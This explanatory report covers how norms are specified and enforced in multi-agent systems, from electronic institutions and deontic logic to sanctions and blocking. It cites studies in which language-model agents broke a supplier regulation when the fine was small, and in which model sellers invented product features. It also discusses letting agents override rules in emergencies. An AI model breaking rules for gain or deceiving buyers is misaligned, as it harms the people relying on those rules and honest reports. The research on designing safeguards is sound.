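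OperA, a model developed by Virginia Dignum, focuses more on how an agent takes on a role. Tomic and colleagues explain that a "social contract" links each agent to its role. The designer defines the organisation in advance, while agents agree to their contracts as they join. A slow robot, for example, might agree to a contract that gives it two hours instead of one to return a tool. The organisation still has a single borrower role, but its terms can differ between borrowers.

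JaCaMo is a programming platform that combines the MOISE family of organisational models with tools for building agents and their shared environment. It represents parts of the organisation as objects that agents can use. In the tool room, for instance, robots could use a digital board to take on roles and see their current duties. Yan and colleagues report that JaCaMo can block prohibited actions as well as respond to violations, and that it allows changes to the organisation's specification.

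Accounts of these systems differ on whether agents can break the rules. Tomic and colleagues write that agents cannot violate norms in MOISE+ or ISLANDER. Yan and colleagues list both blocking and enforcement among the capabilities of EIDE, OperA and JaCaMo, and Fornara and Balke-Visser say that designers using EIDE can include rules that agents can break. The accounts may differ partly because they refer to different versions, since the later rule language for electronic institutions added fines for missed obligations.

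### How rigid and how central?

The main objection to electronic institutions is that they are rigid. Artikis and Pitt argue that forcing agents to comply is rarely desirable, because it may discourage them from joining, and that it can fail if the device that blocks violations is faulty. Their argument is part of a wider dispute over whether to block violations or punish them. The software in an electronic institution may also reject harmless behaviour that nobody thought to include. For example, it would refuse a buyer's payment before the settlement scene opened, even though early payment would suit everyone.

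A designer can allow agents more flexibility by specifying what each message commits an agent to, rather than a fixed sequence of messages. Munindar Singh and his colleagues write a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that agent x owes it to agent y to make p true, and that a group G will settle any dispute. If p is "the buyer has paid 80 euros", the buyer can pay before or after it collects the fish. But Artikis and Pitt doubt that commitments alone can specify an auction, because the rules must also establish who has the power to place a bid and so change the current price.

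In the market's bidding scene, the order of messages decides who gets the box, so strict control protects the other buyers. The order of payment and delivery matters less, so commitments could give the agents more freedom there. A designer can also make a scene less rigid by adding moves, such as a late payment with a surcharge, but she has to think of them beforehand.

Changing the rules while the institution is running is harder. Yan and colleagues found that EIDE has no basic operations for this, although other researchers have proposed extensions that provide them. An auction house could close for the night and reopen with a new specification, but a warehouse that runs around the clock would have more trouble finding a time to switch.

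Critics also object to the dependence on central software. Yan and colleagues classify EIDE, OperA and JaCaMo as fully centralised. EIDE has many governors, but a single model of the organisation determines how they enforce the rules. This keeps enforcement consistent, because the governors do not have to negotiate what a rule means. But centralised systems are difficult to scale up. Artikis and Pitt surveyed four approaches to specifying open systems, including electronic institutions, and found no demonstration of a framework that could check its rules, monitor compliance and advise agents during operation in a large system.

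To address the problem of scale, García-Camino extends AMELI so that different activities can run on different computers. Separate managers carry obligations from one activity to another, which spreads the workload. Participants still depend on the operator, who chooses the rules and runs the governors. A dishonest auction house could delay one buyer's messages by a fraction of a second so that a rival buyer wins. To prove this, buyers would need an independent record of when each message arrived.

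This dependence matters more for some activities than for others. A fish auction already has an auctioneer whom everyone must trust, so running it through central software adds little new risk. Two robots that meet in an aisle would gain nothing from entering a scene and waiting for their governors, because a rule to keep right would get them past each other immediately. The warehouse designer could therefore use an institution to manage tool lending and a social law to direct traffic. If the institution's software failed, borrowing would stop, but the robots could still move without colliding.

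## How is a norm written for a machine, and why would an agent obey it?

Software cannot apply the norm "a borrower ought to return every tool to its storage area" until someone defines what "ought" means, when the duty begins and what counts as breaking it. Philosophers had already developed a logic of "ought", which researchers on multi-agent systems adopted.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

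Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. It places an operator in front of a statement p, such as "the wrench is on its shelf". O p means that p ought to be the case, P p that p is permitted, and F p that p is forbidden. The first operator is enough to define the other two:

- F p means the same as O ¬p. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.
- P p means the same as ¬O ¬p. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.

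Standard deontic logic, the best-known version, also assumes that O p and O ¬p are never both true, so nobody has contradictory duties. It follows that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. P p does not imply that p may be left undone, although in everyday speech "you may return the wrench" suggests that you may also keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* uses "omissible" for what someone may leave undone and "optional" for what someone may either do or leave undone.

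In deontic logic, O p means that p is obligatory. Unlike necessity, obligation does not imply truth, so the logic can represent a violation as O p ∧ ¬p.

O p also leaves out who has to act. If the storekeeper fetches the wrench, p becomes true although the borrower has done nothing. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) uses a notation from the philosophers Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl that names the agent. In it, "Shall Do(x, p)" means that x shall see to it that p. A robot can see to it that a door is open, see to it that the door is shut, or do nothing about the door. A set of rules may permit any combination of these three, as long as it permits at least one, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possible positions. "The robot need not open the door" fits six of the seven, so a designer who writes only that has not specified which of the six applies.

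### A duty that begins with a breach

Standard deontic logic runs into trouble with duties that arise because someone has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. A warehouse version needs four statements, where r stands for "the robot returns the wrench" and m for "the robot reports the wrench missing":

1. The robot ought to return the wrench: O r
2. It ought to be that if the robot returns the wrench, it does not report it missing: O(r → ¬m)
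3. If the robot does not return the wrench, it ought to report it missing: ¬r → O m
4. The robot does not return the wrench: ¬r

Statements 1 and 2 together imply O ¬m, that the robot ought not to report the wrench missing, while statements 3 and 4 imply O m, that it ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations, so the statements are contradictory in it, even though they are ordinary, sensible instructions that seem compatible.

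The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through the same puzzle with a promise to help a friend, and explains why quick repairs fail. Allowing contradictory duties fails because, in the usual systems, a single contradiction makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬r → m), in the same form as statement 2, fails because this formula follows from statement 1 alone, as does "it ought to be that if the robot does not return the wrench, it repaints the warehouse". The duty to report would add nothing to the duty to return. And if the designer keeps the original four statements and tolerates the contradiction, she can still derive O(r ∧ m), a duty to return the wrench and also report it missing.

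José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more elaborate solution, which removes the contradiction by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. Ideally the robot ought to return the wrench and make no report, but once it has decided to keep the wrench, its actual obligation is to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide the robot, and suggests that the two duties differ only in when they are in force. On this reading, the duty to return the wrench holds while the robot can still do so, and the duty to report begins once it is settled that the robot will not return it.

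### The working form of a norm

A computer with a clock can easily keep track of when a duty is in force. Practical systems therefore often write norms as conditional rules with a start and a deadline. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write a conditional obligation as

⟨c, O(i, p), d, s⟩

A norm for a machine can take this form: if condition c holds, agent i must make p true before deadline d, or sanction s follows. For example, a reviewer assigned a paper must return the review before the conference notifies authors, or be blacklisted. The warehouse's tool rule has the same form.

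| Part | Tool rule |
|---|---|
| **Who is bound (i)** | The robot that borrowed the tool |
| **What is required (p)** | The tool is on its own shelf |
| **When the duty starts (c)** | The storekeeper issues the tool to that robot |
| **Deadline (d)** | One hour after issue |
| **What follows a breach (s)** | The robot may not borrow another tool |

*Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists similar parts and adds rewards for agents that comply.

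Alechina, Dastani and Logan's later survey in the Journal of Applied Logics defines when an agent has obeyed or violated such a norm. Suppose the storekeeper issues wrench 7 to the newcomer's robot at 10:00.

1. **Activation.** The condition is now true, so the software creates a specific obligation: this robot must have wrench 7 on its shelf by 11:00. Issuing the wrench takes a moment, but the obligation stays in force afterwards.
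2. **Notice.** The software sends the robot the obligation, its deadline and the sanction, so that the robot can take them into account.
3. **Fulfilment.** If the wrench reaches its shelf by 11:00, the robot has met the obligation and the software removes it. A wrench that arrives exactly at 11:00 counts as on time.
4. **Violation.** If 11:00 comes and the wrench has not been back on its shelf, the robot has violated the norm and the software suspends its right to borrow.

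The software needs a record of earlier events to determine whether the robot broke the rule. A snapshot of the warehouse at 11:05 is not enough, because a robot holding wrench 7 at that time might have returned it at 10:40 and borrowed it again at 10:50.

The obligation also ends when the robot violates it. Under this norm alone, a robot that did not mind being suspended could keep the wrench for good, so the designer needs further duties that begin with the breach. The survey gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, failing that must pay it with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, and failing that with 10 per cent interest within a month. With the symbol ⊗ for "failing that", the designer could write:

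borrowed ⇒ return within an hour ⊗ return within a day and pay a late fee ⊗ pay for a new wrench within a week

The same technique deals with Chisholm's puzzle. The robot's duty to return the wrench on time ends at 11:00, and its duty to report the wrench missing starts then, so the robot never has both duties at once.

Prohibitions have the same parts, but an agent that hasn't acted by the deadline has complied, whereas with an obligation it would be in violation. After a spill, for example, the designer might forbid robots to enter an aisle until the floor is dry, and a robot that stays out until then has complied. Alechina and colleagues apply the sanction for a missed obligation once, but the sanction for a prohibition every time an agent breaks it. A permission needs no sanction because nobody can violate it. It can make an exception to a prohibition, as the policy for repair robots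 did at the warehouse gate.

Logicians disagree about whether temporal logic, which describes what is true always, eventually or until something else happens, can express realistic norms. One paper argued that it could not, using a privacy rule that bans collecting personal data without a court's authorisation but excuses anyone who destroys the data before accessing it. In the Journal of Applied Logics, Alechina, Dastani and Logan attribute the problem to a poor translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen", since a robot permitted to leave a building may never do so. They use temporal logic to sort whole courses of events into those that comply with the rule, those in which someone has made up for a breach, and those that violate the rule. This method gives the right answer in the privacy case.

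### Rules for everyone and promises to one agent

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed a similar format for describing rules in human societies, called the grammar of institutions. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues call it the most common format for norms and illustrate its five parts with a train ticket. A passenger (the attributes) must (the deontic) have a valid ticket (the aim) when riding public transport (the condition), or else pay a fine (the "or else"). The format is also called ADICO, after its five parts.

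Unlike the conditional norm, the grammar has no separate place for a deadline, so the tool rule's one-hour limit would have to go into the aim or the condition. The grammar is more useful for describing what follows a breach. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the "or else" is usually another norm. The passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and may refuse to pay that too. The sequence ends only with a punishment that someone can force on the violator. A late fee for the wrench would need a punishment of this kind behind it, but suspension would not, because the storekeeper can simply stop lending to the robot.

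Agents can also bind themselves to one another. Singh and his colleagues formalised commitments, in which one agent owes it to another to make something true. In *Autonomous agents with norms*, Dignum (1999) places norms on three levels: private, contract and convention. The tool rule fits best at the convention level because it applies to every borrower, while one robot's promise to hand another the wrench at noon fits best at the contract level. If the second robot no longer needs the wrench, it can release the first from its promise, since nobody else loses by it. But it cannot excuse the first robot from the tool rule, because all the other borrowers rely on that rule.

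Winikoff and colleagues note that commitments usually do not specify a sanction. An agent therefore does not know what penalty it would face for breaking a commitment, and cannot weigh that penalty against the benefit. The lack of a sanction matters little between robots that will need each other again, but it matters more when one is about to leave the warehouse.

### Agents built to obey

A precise norm does not by itself give an agent a reason to follow it. The simplest solution is to build obedience into how the agent chooses its actions. Odelstad and Boman describe an agent that removes every action the norms forbid, then picks the remaining action it ranks highest.

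One example is a group of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot tries to collect as much as possible and can move one square at a time. Each has a protected area of three squares by three around it, and eight norms limit how far the areas of two robots may overlap. For example, if two areas do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes them to overlap by two or three squares. If a robot can reach a neighbouring pile of waste only by a forbidden move, it will leave the pile alone, however large it is.

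Other robots can predict such an agent easily, but the agent depends on a good set of norms. If two conflicting norms forbid every move, the robot has nothing left to choose from. In an open system, the warehouse designer also cannot ensure that the newcomer's robot works this way.

### Agents that decide whether to obey

In *Deliberate Normative Agents*, Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) proposed an agent that represents norms explicitly and can reason about whether to follow them. They described the decisions such an agent has to make but gave no concrete method for making them, and later researchers supplied several.

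BOID is an architecture named after the four kinds of attitude it gives an agent: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each attitude takes the form of a rule, "if a, then b". The agent applies its rules in a fixed order and skips any rule whose result would contradict what it has already concluded, which gives it a consistent set of goals.

The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics gives the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference. It is obliged to book a cheap room and also to book a room near the venue, but believes that no cheap room is near the venue. If the obligation about price comes first in the order, the agent adopts the goal of a cheap room. It infers from its beliefs that the room will not be near the venue, so it skips the second obligation. With the opposite order, it books an expensive room nearby, so in either case it meets one obligation and violates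 the other.

The order also determines whether an agent is "social", putting its obligations before its own desires, or "selfish", doing the reverse. Suppose the newcomer's robot has finished with the wrench. It desires to start its next job at once, is obliged to return the wrench, and believes it cannot do both in time. A selfish robot adopts the next job as its goal and does not fulfill the obligation. A social robot returns the wrench and delays the job. Beliefs should come before both obligations and desires, because otherwise the robot could adopt a plan it believes is impossible.

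An agent that ranks kinds of attitude in a fixed order does not consider how much is at stake. The social robot would make another agent wait for urgent help while it returned a screwdriver. In N-2APL, a programming language by Alechina and colleagues, an agent instead ranks individual goals and sanctions. A reviewer who normally puts avoiding the blacklist first may still miss the deadline because of a family emergency.

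Their agent also checks whether it has to choose. Suppose it is 10:30, and the robot has to return the wrench and finish a job by 11:00. Returning the wrench takes 10 minutes. If the job takes 15 minutes, the robot can do one after the other and finish by 10:55. If the job takes 25 minutes, the robot cannot do both, so it drops whichever ranks lower. This calculation assumes that the robot knows in advance how long each plan takes.

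Alechina and colleagues assume that one high-ranking goal outweighs any number of lower ones. A robot that ranks a delivery above avoiding a late fee would therefore incur a hundred late fees to make one delivery. They show that without this assumption, an agent's reasoning about its norms becomes intractable.

An agent that assigns numbers to outcomes can make finer trade-offs. If complying costs it c, the sanction would cost it s, and it expects to be caught with probability q, then a purely self-interested agent complies when

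c < q × s

Suppose that returning the wrench costs the newcomer 3 and the fine for keeping it is 20. If the warehouse catches one offender in ten, the expected fine is 2, so his robot keeps the wrench. If it catches one in four, the expected fine is 5, so the robot returns it. The agent responds to the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine, and its estimate of that chance may be wrong.

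Winikoff and colleagues doubt that such calculations describe how people decide. A passenger may buy a ticket to avoid embarrassment or to feel like a good citizen, even if riding without one would be cheaper on average. They therefore describe each option by several properties, such as cost, speed, loss of reputation and contribution to the public good, and give each agent its own preferences among these properties.

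The method turns a norm into a goal with three plans. For the ticket rule, the plans are to buy a ticket, to ride without one and risk the fine, or to do nothing because the rule does not apply. The agent links this goal to its plan for taking the train and chooses among the options as it runs. It can add buying a ticket to its train plan, knowingly break the rule, or decide that driving is better after counting the ticket price. The earlier systems in the paper's comparison either could not do all three or required changes to the agent's programming platform.

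Bans on a state of affairs are harder for this method than bans on an action. To avoid being on a train without a ticket, an agent would have to predict which of its plans lead to that state, and common platforms do not do this. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state, such as boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two rules are not equivalent, since a passenger might board with a ticket and then lose it.

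### Should an agent be able to break a norm?

The argument for letting agents break norms is that no rule-maker foresees every case. Winikoff and colleagues describe people who broke a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families. A robot that can only obey will follow a rule even when that defeats the rule's purpose. If the tool rule makes a robot return the only wrench that could close a leaking valve, the warehouse floods and every borrower is worse off.

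However, an agent that can judge when a norm should give way can also judge badly or in its own favour. The newcomer thinks better performance is a good reason to keep the wrench. In the lockdown example, a visit that seemed justified to one family could put strangers at risk. Norms are useful largely because agents can rely on one another to follow them, and that reliance weakens if each agent decides its own exceptions.

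The objection is strong against agents that weigh only their own interests, but weaker when the agent bears the consequences of its decision and others can check its reason afterwards. A robot that uses the wrench on the valve, reports the delay and accepts its suspension lets the others judge whether it was right. If they agree that it was, the designer can add a permission for emergencies so that the next robot does not have to break a rule. Discretion is therefore most useful in rare cases that nobody has provided for, and least useful when the same excuse keeps coming up.

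### Can language models recognise norms?

All the agents described so far need someone to translate norms into symbols. Language models can use norms written in ordinary words, if they understand them correctly. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested this understanding in five models that process both text and images.

The study used five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six short stories. In two, someone followed the norm and was praised in one but not in the other. In three, someone broke it and received no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolded both the offender and the other bystanders who had not objected. This story involves a metanorm, a norm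 about how to respond when others break a norm.

The 30 stories also came as four-panel comic strips. Each model answered eight questions about every story and every comic, such as what the norm was, whether anyone had violated it and whether anyone had punished others for not punishing a violation. This gave 240 answers per model in each format. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers. Outside evaluators checked two of the five norms and agreed with the researchers on at least 95 per cent of the questions.

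| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

GPT-4o, the best of the five models, thus made 3 mistakes on the text stories and 18 on the comics. Across both formats, the models did best on stories about violations, with a median accuracy of 95.8 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent on stories in which someone followed the norm. They did worst on the metanorm stories, at 75 per cent. Those stories required a model to work out who had broken the norm, who had punished the offender, and who had been punished for standing by.

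The comics themselves may have caused some of the errors on images. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble following the order of the scenes, and found that a few comics could plausibly illustrate a different norm, such as politeness. GPT-4o had also produced the stories and pictures, which might have given it an advantage. The researchers therefore had another program draw the six littering comics, and GPT-4o still came first.

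The five models were at least a generation old by late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because littering and queueing are familiar from many texts. A model's training data would not include this warehouse's one-hour limit for a wrench. Recognising a violation in a story is also different from avoiding one, so the newcomer's robot could answer all eight questions correctly and still keep the wrench.

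Writing norms in ordinary language saves the work of encoding them and lets an agent apply them to situations that nobody has modelled. "Put tools back where others can find them" still applies when a shelf breaks or the storeroom moves, but the formal condition "wrench 7 is on shelf 7" does not cover those cases. However, a formal norm produces the same result every time, and software can check in advance whether it conflicts with another norm. With an ordinary-language norm such as "return tools promptly", one robot may take "promptly" to mean within ten minutes and another by the end of the day, and neither has clearly broken the rule.

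A designer can combine the two by having a language model draft formal norms from a written rulebook, but she still has to check the draft. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT extracted norms from contracts but sometimes invented content or lost nuances. For the tool rule, she could define the borrower, the deadline and the sanction formally, and have a model judge only the parts that are hard to define, such as whether a robot that returned a tool late had a real emergency.

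## Should a violation be blocked or punished?

Suspending a late borrower is a response to a wrench that is already missing. The warehouse designer could act earlier by fitting the exit with a door that does not open for a robot carrying a tool. Or she could leave the exit open and fine the owner of any robot whose tool is missing after an hour. Blocking a violation, as the door does, is called regimentation, and punishing one, as the fine does, is called enforcement. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Latin for "where there is law, there is punishment"), treat them as two ways of making an institution's norms affect agents.

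### The case for a door

The door works on every robot, whatever its owner wants. The door's designer does not have to know how much the newcomer gains by keeping a wrench, whether he can afford a fine, or whether his robot will ever come back. The wrench also stays in the building, so other borrowers need not wait for a replacement.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an example of blocking a violation in an office building in summer. An agent for the electricity grid offers payment for using less power between 2 and 4 p.m., and the agent that operates the building proposes to save 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling water warm by three degrees. Before any command reaches the equipment, a separate program called the verifier tests the proposal on a thermal model. The model predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, give or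 take one degree. The verifier rejects the proposal because the temperature could reach 28.5, above the hard limit of 28 degrees for occupied rooms. The building's agent then proposes to save 120 kilowatts with some cooling beforehand, which keeps the upper estimate at 27.9, and the verifier accepts. If the building had relied on a fine instead, the occupants might have sat in overheated rooms, and the fine would have come only afterwards. Ghoroghi made up this example to illustrate the design and has not tested it.

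Blocking a violation requires a mechanism that can stop the agent before it acts. According to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), blocking every forbidden action is often difficult or impossible. For example, a warehouse door can stop a robot from taking a wrench out of the building, but not from hiding it behind a crate.

Blocking also prevents an agent from breaking a rule in an emergency that the designer did not foresee, such as the fire that sends a robot to the gate with a wrench in its gripper. King makes the same objection using the example of a driver who urgently needs to break the speed limit.

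Duties to act are even harder to enforce by blocking, because blocking a robot's actions does not return a wrench to its shelf. The designer can block something else the robot wants until it has done its duty, as the auction house keeps buyers in the settlement scene until they pay. But a robot barred from leaving the warehouse until it returns the wrench could still keep it all day if it had plenty of work inside.

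Finally, a block can be mistaken. Ghoroghi's verifier rejects any plan that might break the ceiling, so it will sometimes reject a safe one. He therefore wants it to give reasons for each rejection, and agents to be able to appeal to human auditors and receive compensation for the verifier's errors. An appeal may still come too late for the agent to do the job.

### The case for a fine

A fine leaves a robot free to break the rule in an emergency, as with the leaking valve, and a person can consider its excuse the next day and cancel the fine. A door would have to detect the emergency within seconds. Fines also work for duties to act, and in places where nobody can build a barrier. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, complained that most open systems of the time constrained agents' behaviour directly, which severely limited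 their autonomy.

But unlike the door, a fine works only if someone notices that the wrench is missing, connects it to the right owner, and takes away something the owner values.

Someone also has to carry out the punishment. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) includes a short sample program that assigns this job to an agent. In the program, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice misses the deadline, the program creates a fine, unless Alice is in an emergency. The fine obliges another agent, Bob, to collect it within two seconds, and the penalty for failing to do so is removal from the system.

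Such a chain has to end with something the offender cannot refuse. In King's example, when a train passenger will not pay the fine for riding without a ticket, the guard throws the passenger off, which is a form of blocking. A system of punishments therefore still needs a point of control, but that point can be far from the original violation, for example at the storekeeper's counter instead of the exit.

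### How large must the sanction be?

The comparison by which a self-interested agent decides whether to comply also tells the designer how large the sanction must be. Let g be what an agent gains by violating the rule, p the probability that the system catches and punishes it, and S the size of the sanction. A violation is then worth g − pS on average, and obeying is worth 0. Violating does not pay if

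pS ≥ g

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition for companies run by language models, which it then tests in a simulated market. A company's gain is the extra profit it makes from dividing the market instead of competing, and its sanction includes both fines and the profit it loses while suspended.

Suppose that keeping a specialised tool is worth 100 euros to the newcomer, and the warehouse catches one violation in four. The fine must be at least 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400 euros to offset his gain on average. If the fine were only 100 euros, he would pay 25 euros on average and still gain 75.

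Announcing a fine that is too small can lead to less compliance than announcing none. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions gave the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it always complied again. The smaller fine equalled the saving from using the uncertified supplier, so when an audit was unlikely, an agent that cared only about cost would expect to save money by breaking the rule.

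Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra time. Only some of the models showed a similar effect. Gemma 4 fell from 100 to 48 per cent, but five models stayed at 100 and most of the other declines were small for a test with at most 25 trials per condition. The models also read about fines without having to pay them.

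Agents that treat a fine as a price are a problem for some rules but not others. Tomic and colleagues report a general consensus that agents in open systems may break a norm if they are better off paying for the violation. The warehouse designer may be happy to let an owner keep a wrench for another hour if the fee covers the inconvenience to others, but she would not want to let anyone block a fire exit for a fee.

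### When honest agents are punished too

The condition pS ≥ g does not account for obedient agents that the system punishes by mistake. For instance, a borrower may return a tool, and another robot may knock it off the shelf before the storekeeper checks. The following extension is this report's own simple calculation, not a result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

Let f be the probability that an agent is punished although it obeyed. Obeying now costs fS on average, so violating does not pay if g − pS ≤ −fS, which means

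(p − f)S ≥ g

The difference between the two probabilities now determines how well the sanction deters. If the warehouse catches 25 per cent of violators but also fines 5 per cent of honest borrowers, the fine must be at least 100 ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = 500 euros. The table shows what happens as mistakes become more common.

| Honest borrowers fined by mistake | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost to an honest borrower per loan |
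|---|---|---|
| 0% | €400 | €0 |
| 5% | €500 | €25 |
| 15% | €1,000 | €150 |
| 20% | €2,000 | €400 |
| 25% | No fine deters | – |

Raising the fine to make up for poor detection therefore drives away honest borrowers. Even if the warehouse wrongly fined only 5 per cent of them, a robot that gains 20 euros from a loan would do better not to borrow. Improving detection helps both the warehouse and honest borrowers. If the warehouse caught half of all violators, with the same 5 per cent error rate, a fine of about 222 euros would be enough, and honest borrowers would lose about 11 euros per loan on average.

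Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a similar problem in a simulated online marketplace where language-model sellers invented product features. The platform could not check the features and saw only buyers' complaints, some of which were mistaken. When it lowered sellers' reputations in proportion to complaints, honest sellers lost 9 per cent of their sales. They kept all their sales when the platform instead ignored complaints up to a threshold slightly above the usual rate of mistaken ones.

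This tolerance lets some dishonesty go unpunished. Suppose that 25 per cent of misled buyers complain, 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5 per cent. By Yang and colleagues' formula, a seller could invent one in eight of the features it adds without penalty. The closer the complaint rates of misled and satisfied buyers are, the more the seller can invent, until the penalty no longer deters it at all.

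The chance of detection can also differ between agents. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that lies by the least trusted sellers draw 4.6 times as many complaints as the same lies by the most trusted. They therefore penalise the most trusted sellers 4.6 times as heavily for each complaint above the threshold.

### Fines, exclusion, reputation and rewards

A fine is the easiest sanction to set using the deterrence condition, but the designer needs a way to collect it. Exclusion requires no payment, since the storekeeper can stop lending. Its severity depends on how much the agent expects to gain from future loans, so it is a harsh penalty for a regular borrower but no penalty for a robot on its last visit. The warehouse also loses any useful work the excluded robot was doing.

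In a reputation system, other agents do much of the punishing by choosing not to deal with an offender. This shares the work among many agents, but false reports can spread as easily as true ones.

Yan and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions. A reward suits an agent that has nothing to lose, but the designer has to give it every time an agent obeys, whereas she seldom has to collect a fine that deters violations.

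A deposit avoids much of this expense, because the borrower pays in advance and gets the money back on returning the tool. It also makes detection easier, because the warehouse only has to confirm returns, which honest borrowers have every reason to help with, rather than catch violators. If the storekeeper overlooks 5 per cent of real returns and never confirms a false one, a deposit of about 105 euros (100 ÷ 0.95) is enough to deter the newcomer, whereas a fine would have to be 500 euros. The disadvantage is that owners must have the money before they can borrow.

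### Warnings first, and a way back

Many systems start with a light sanction and increase it if the agent breaks the rule again. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a company that colludes first receives a warning. Continued collusion leads to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last resort is suspension for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

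Companies can also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a company earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks more competitive. It can use the credit to reduce its fine by one level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included this to give companies a reason to stop colluding instead of hiding it better. The same reasoning applies to the tool rule, because a robot that the warehouse has banned for life has no reason to return the wrench.

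Starting with a warning also limits the harm from mistakes, because an honest borrower does not pay 500 euros for the first false report. But the first violation goes unpunished. A robot that visits only once can take a wrench and leave with a warning, and one that visits often can wait for each warning to expire before taking another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that need testing. Warnings are therefore best for violations that the designer can tolerate once.

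### Where deterrence breaks down

Punishment works only if the agent cannot escape it by changing its identity. If a suspended robot can register under a new name for 10 euros, suspension costs its owner little more than 10 euros. If the designer needs a sanction of 400 euros, a new registration must cost at least 400 euros. Cheap identities also weaken lenient rules, because an owner who registers ten robots can get ten first warnings.

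The designer could require identifiers that tie each robot to a responsible person, as Chan and colleagues propose. She could also take a deposit on entry, or lend newcomers only cheap tools until they have returned several. These measures also make entry harder for honest newcomers. A cryptographic key can prove that a robot is the one that came last week, but not that an unfamiliar robot has never been there under another name. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market avoids this problem because the same two companies stay throughout.

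The door doesn't have to identify agents as long as the same rule applies to all of them. If the designer makes an exception for repair robots, the door has to be able to distinguish them from impostors.

Deterrence also fails if the agent does not care about the loss. Ghoroghi points out that a sanction works only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. A fine of 500 euros does little to deter an owner who keeps only 50 euros where the warehouse can take it.

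Language-model agents may also fail to connect a loss with what they did. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, dishonest sellers lost reputation and sales but barely changed what they wrote. The researchers then added an instruction to a seller's prompt after its reputation fell, asking it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the instruction stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. All four were older models by the time of the study. In an open system, the seller's owner could delete the instruction, and the penalty would then work only if the owner noticed the lost sales and changed the agent.

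Letting agents punish one another does not guarantee cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which participants decide how much to contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish others. The option to punish makes people cooperate more, but it did not have this effect on language-model agents of any size tested. Some of them punished the most conspicuous contributors.

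The most serious limit is irreversible harm. The deterrence condition compares the sanction with the violator's gain, which may be far smaller than the damage. If a robot saves one euro by cutting across a walkway, and the warehouse catches one case in four, a fine of 4 euros satisfies the condition even though the robot could kill someone. A much larger fine would discourage careful owners' robots from taking the shortcut but would not stop a robot with a faulty sensor.

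### Which rules call for which response

Ghoroghi would block an action if the harm is immediate, it falls on people who cannot renegotiate the terms, and the system can check the action in time. The temperature ceiling meets all three criteria. The building's carbon budget does not, because one afternoon's emissions add little to the total and forecasts of them are uncertain. He would therefore compare meter readings with the budget afterwards. Persistent overuse would damage an agent's reputation and eventually lead to exclusion.

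The warehouse needs both responses too, along with rewards for some duties.

| Rule | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No robot may enter an aisle while a person is in it. | Block | An injury may be permanent, and a barrier with a sensor can react in time. |
| No tool may leave the building. | Block, but let staff open the door in an emergency | The door can detect a tagged tool, and staff can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. |
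| A borrower must return its tool within an hour. | Take a deposit, and suspend repeat offenders | No gate can return the tool, and a late return does little lasting harm. |
| A robot must report a tool that it has damaged. | Reward the report | Often only the robot knows about the damage, and a fine for causing it would encourage silence. |

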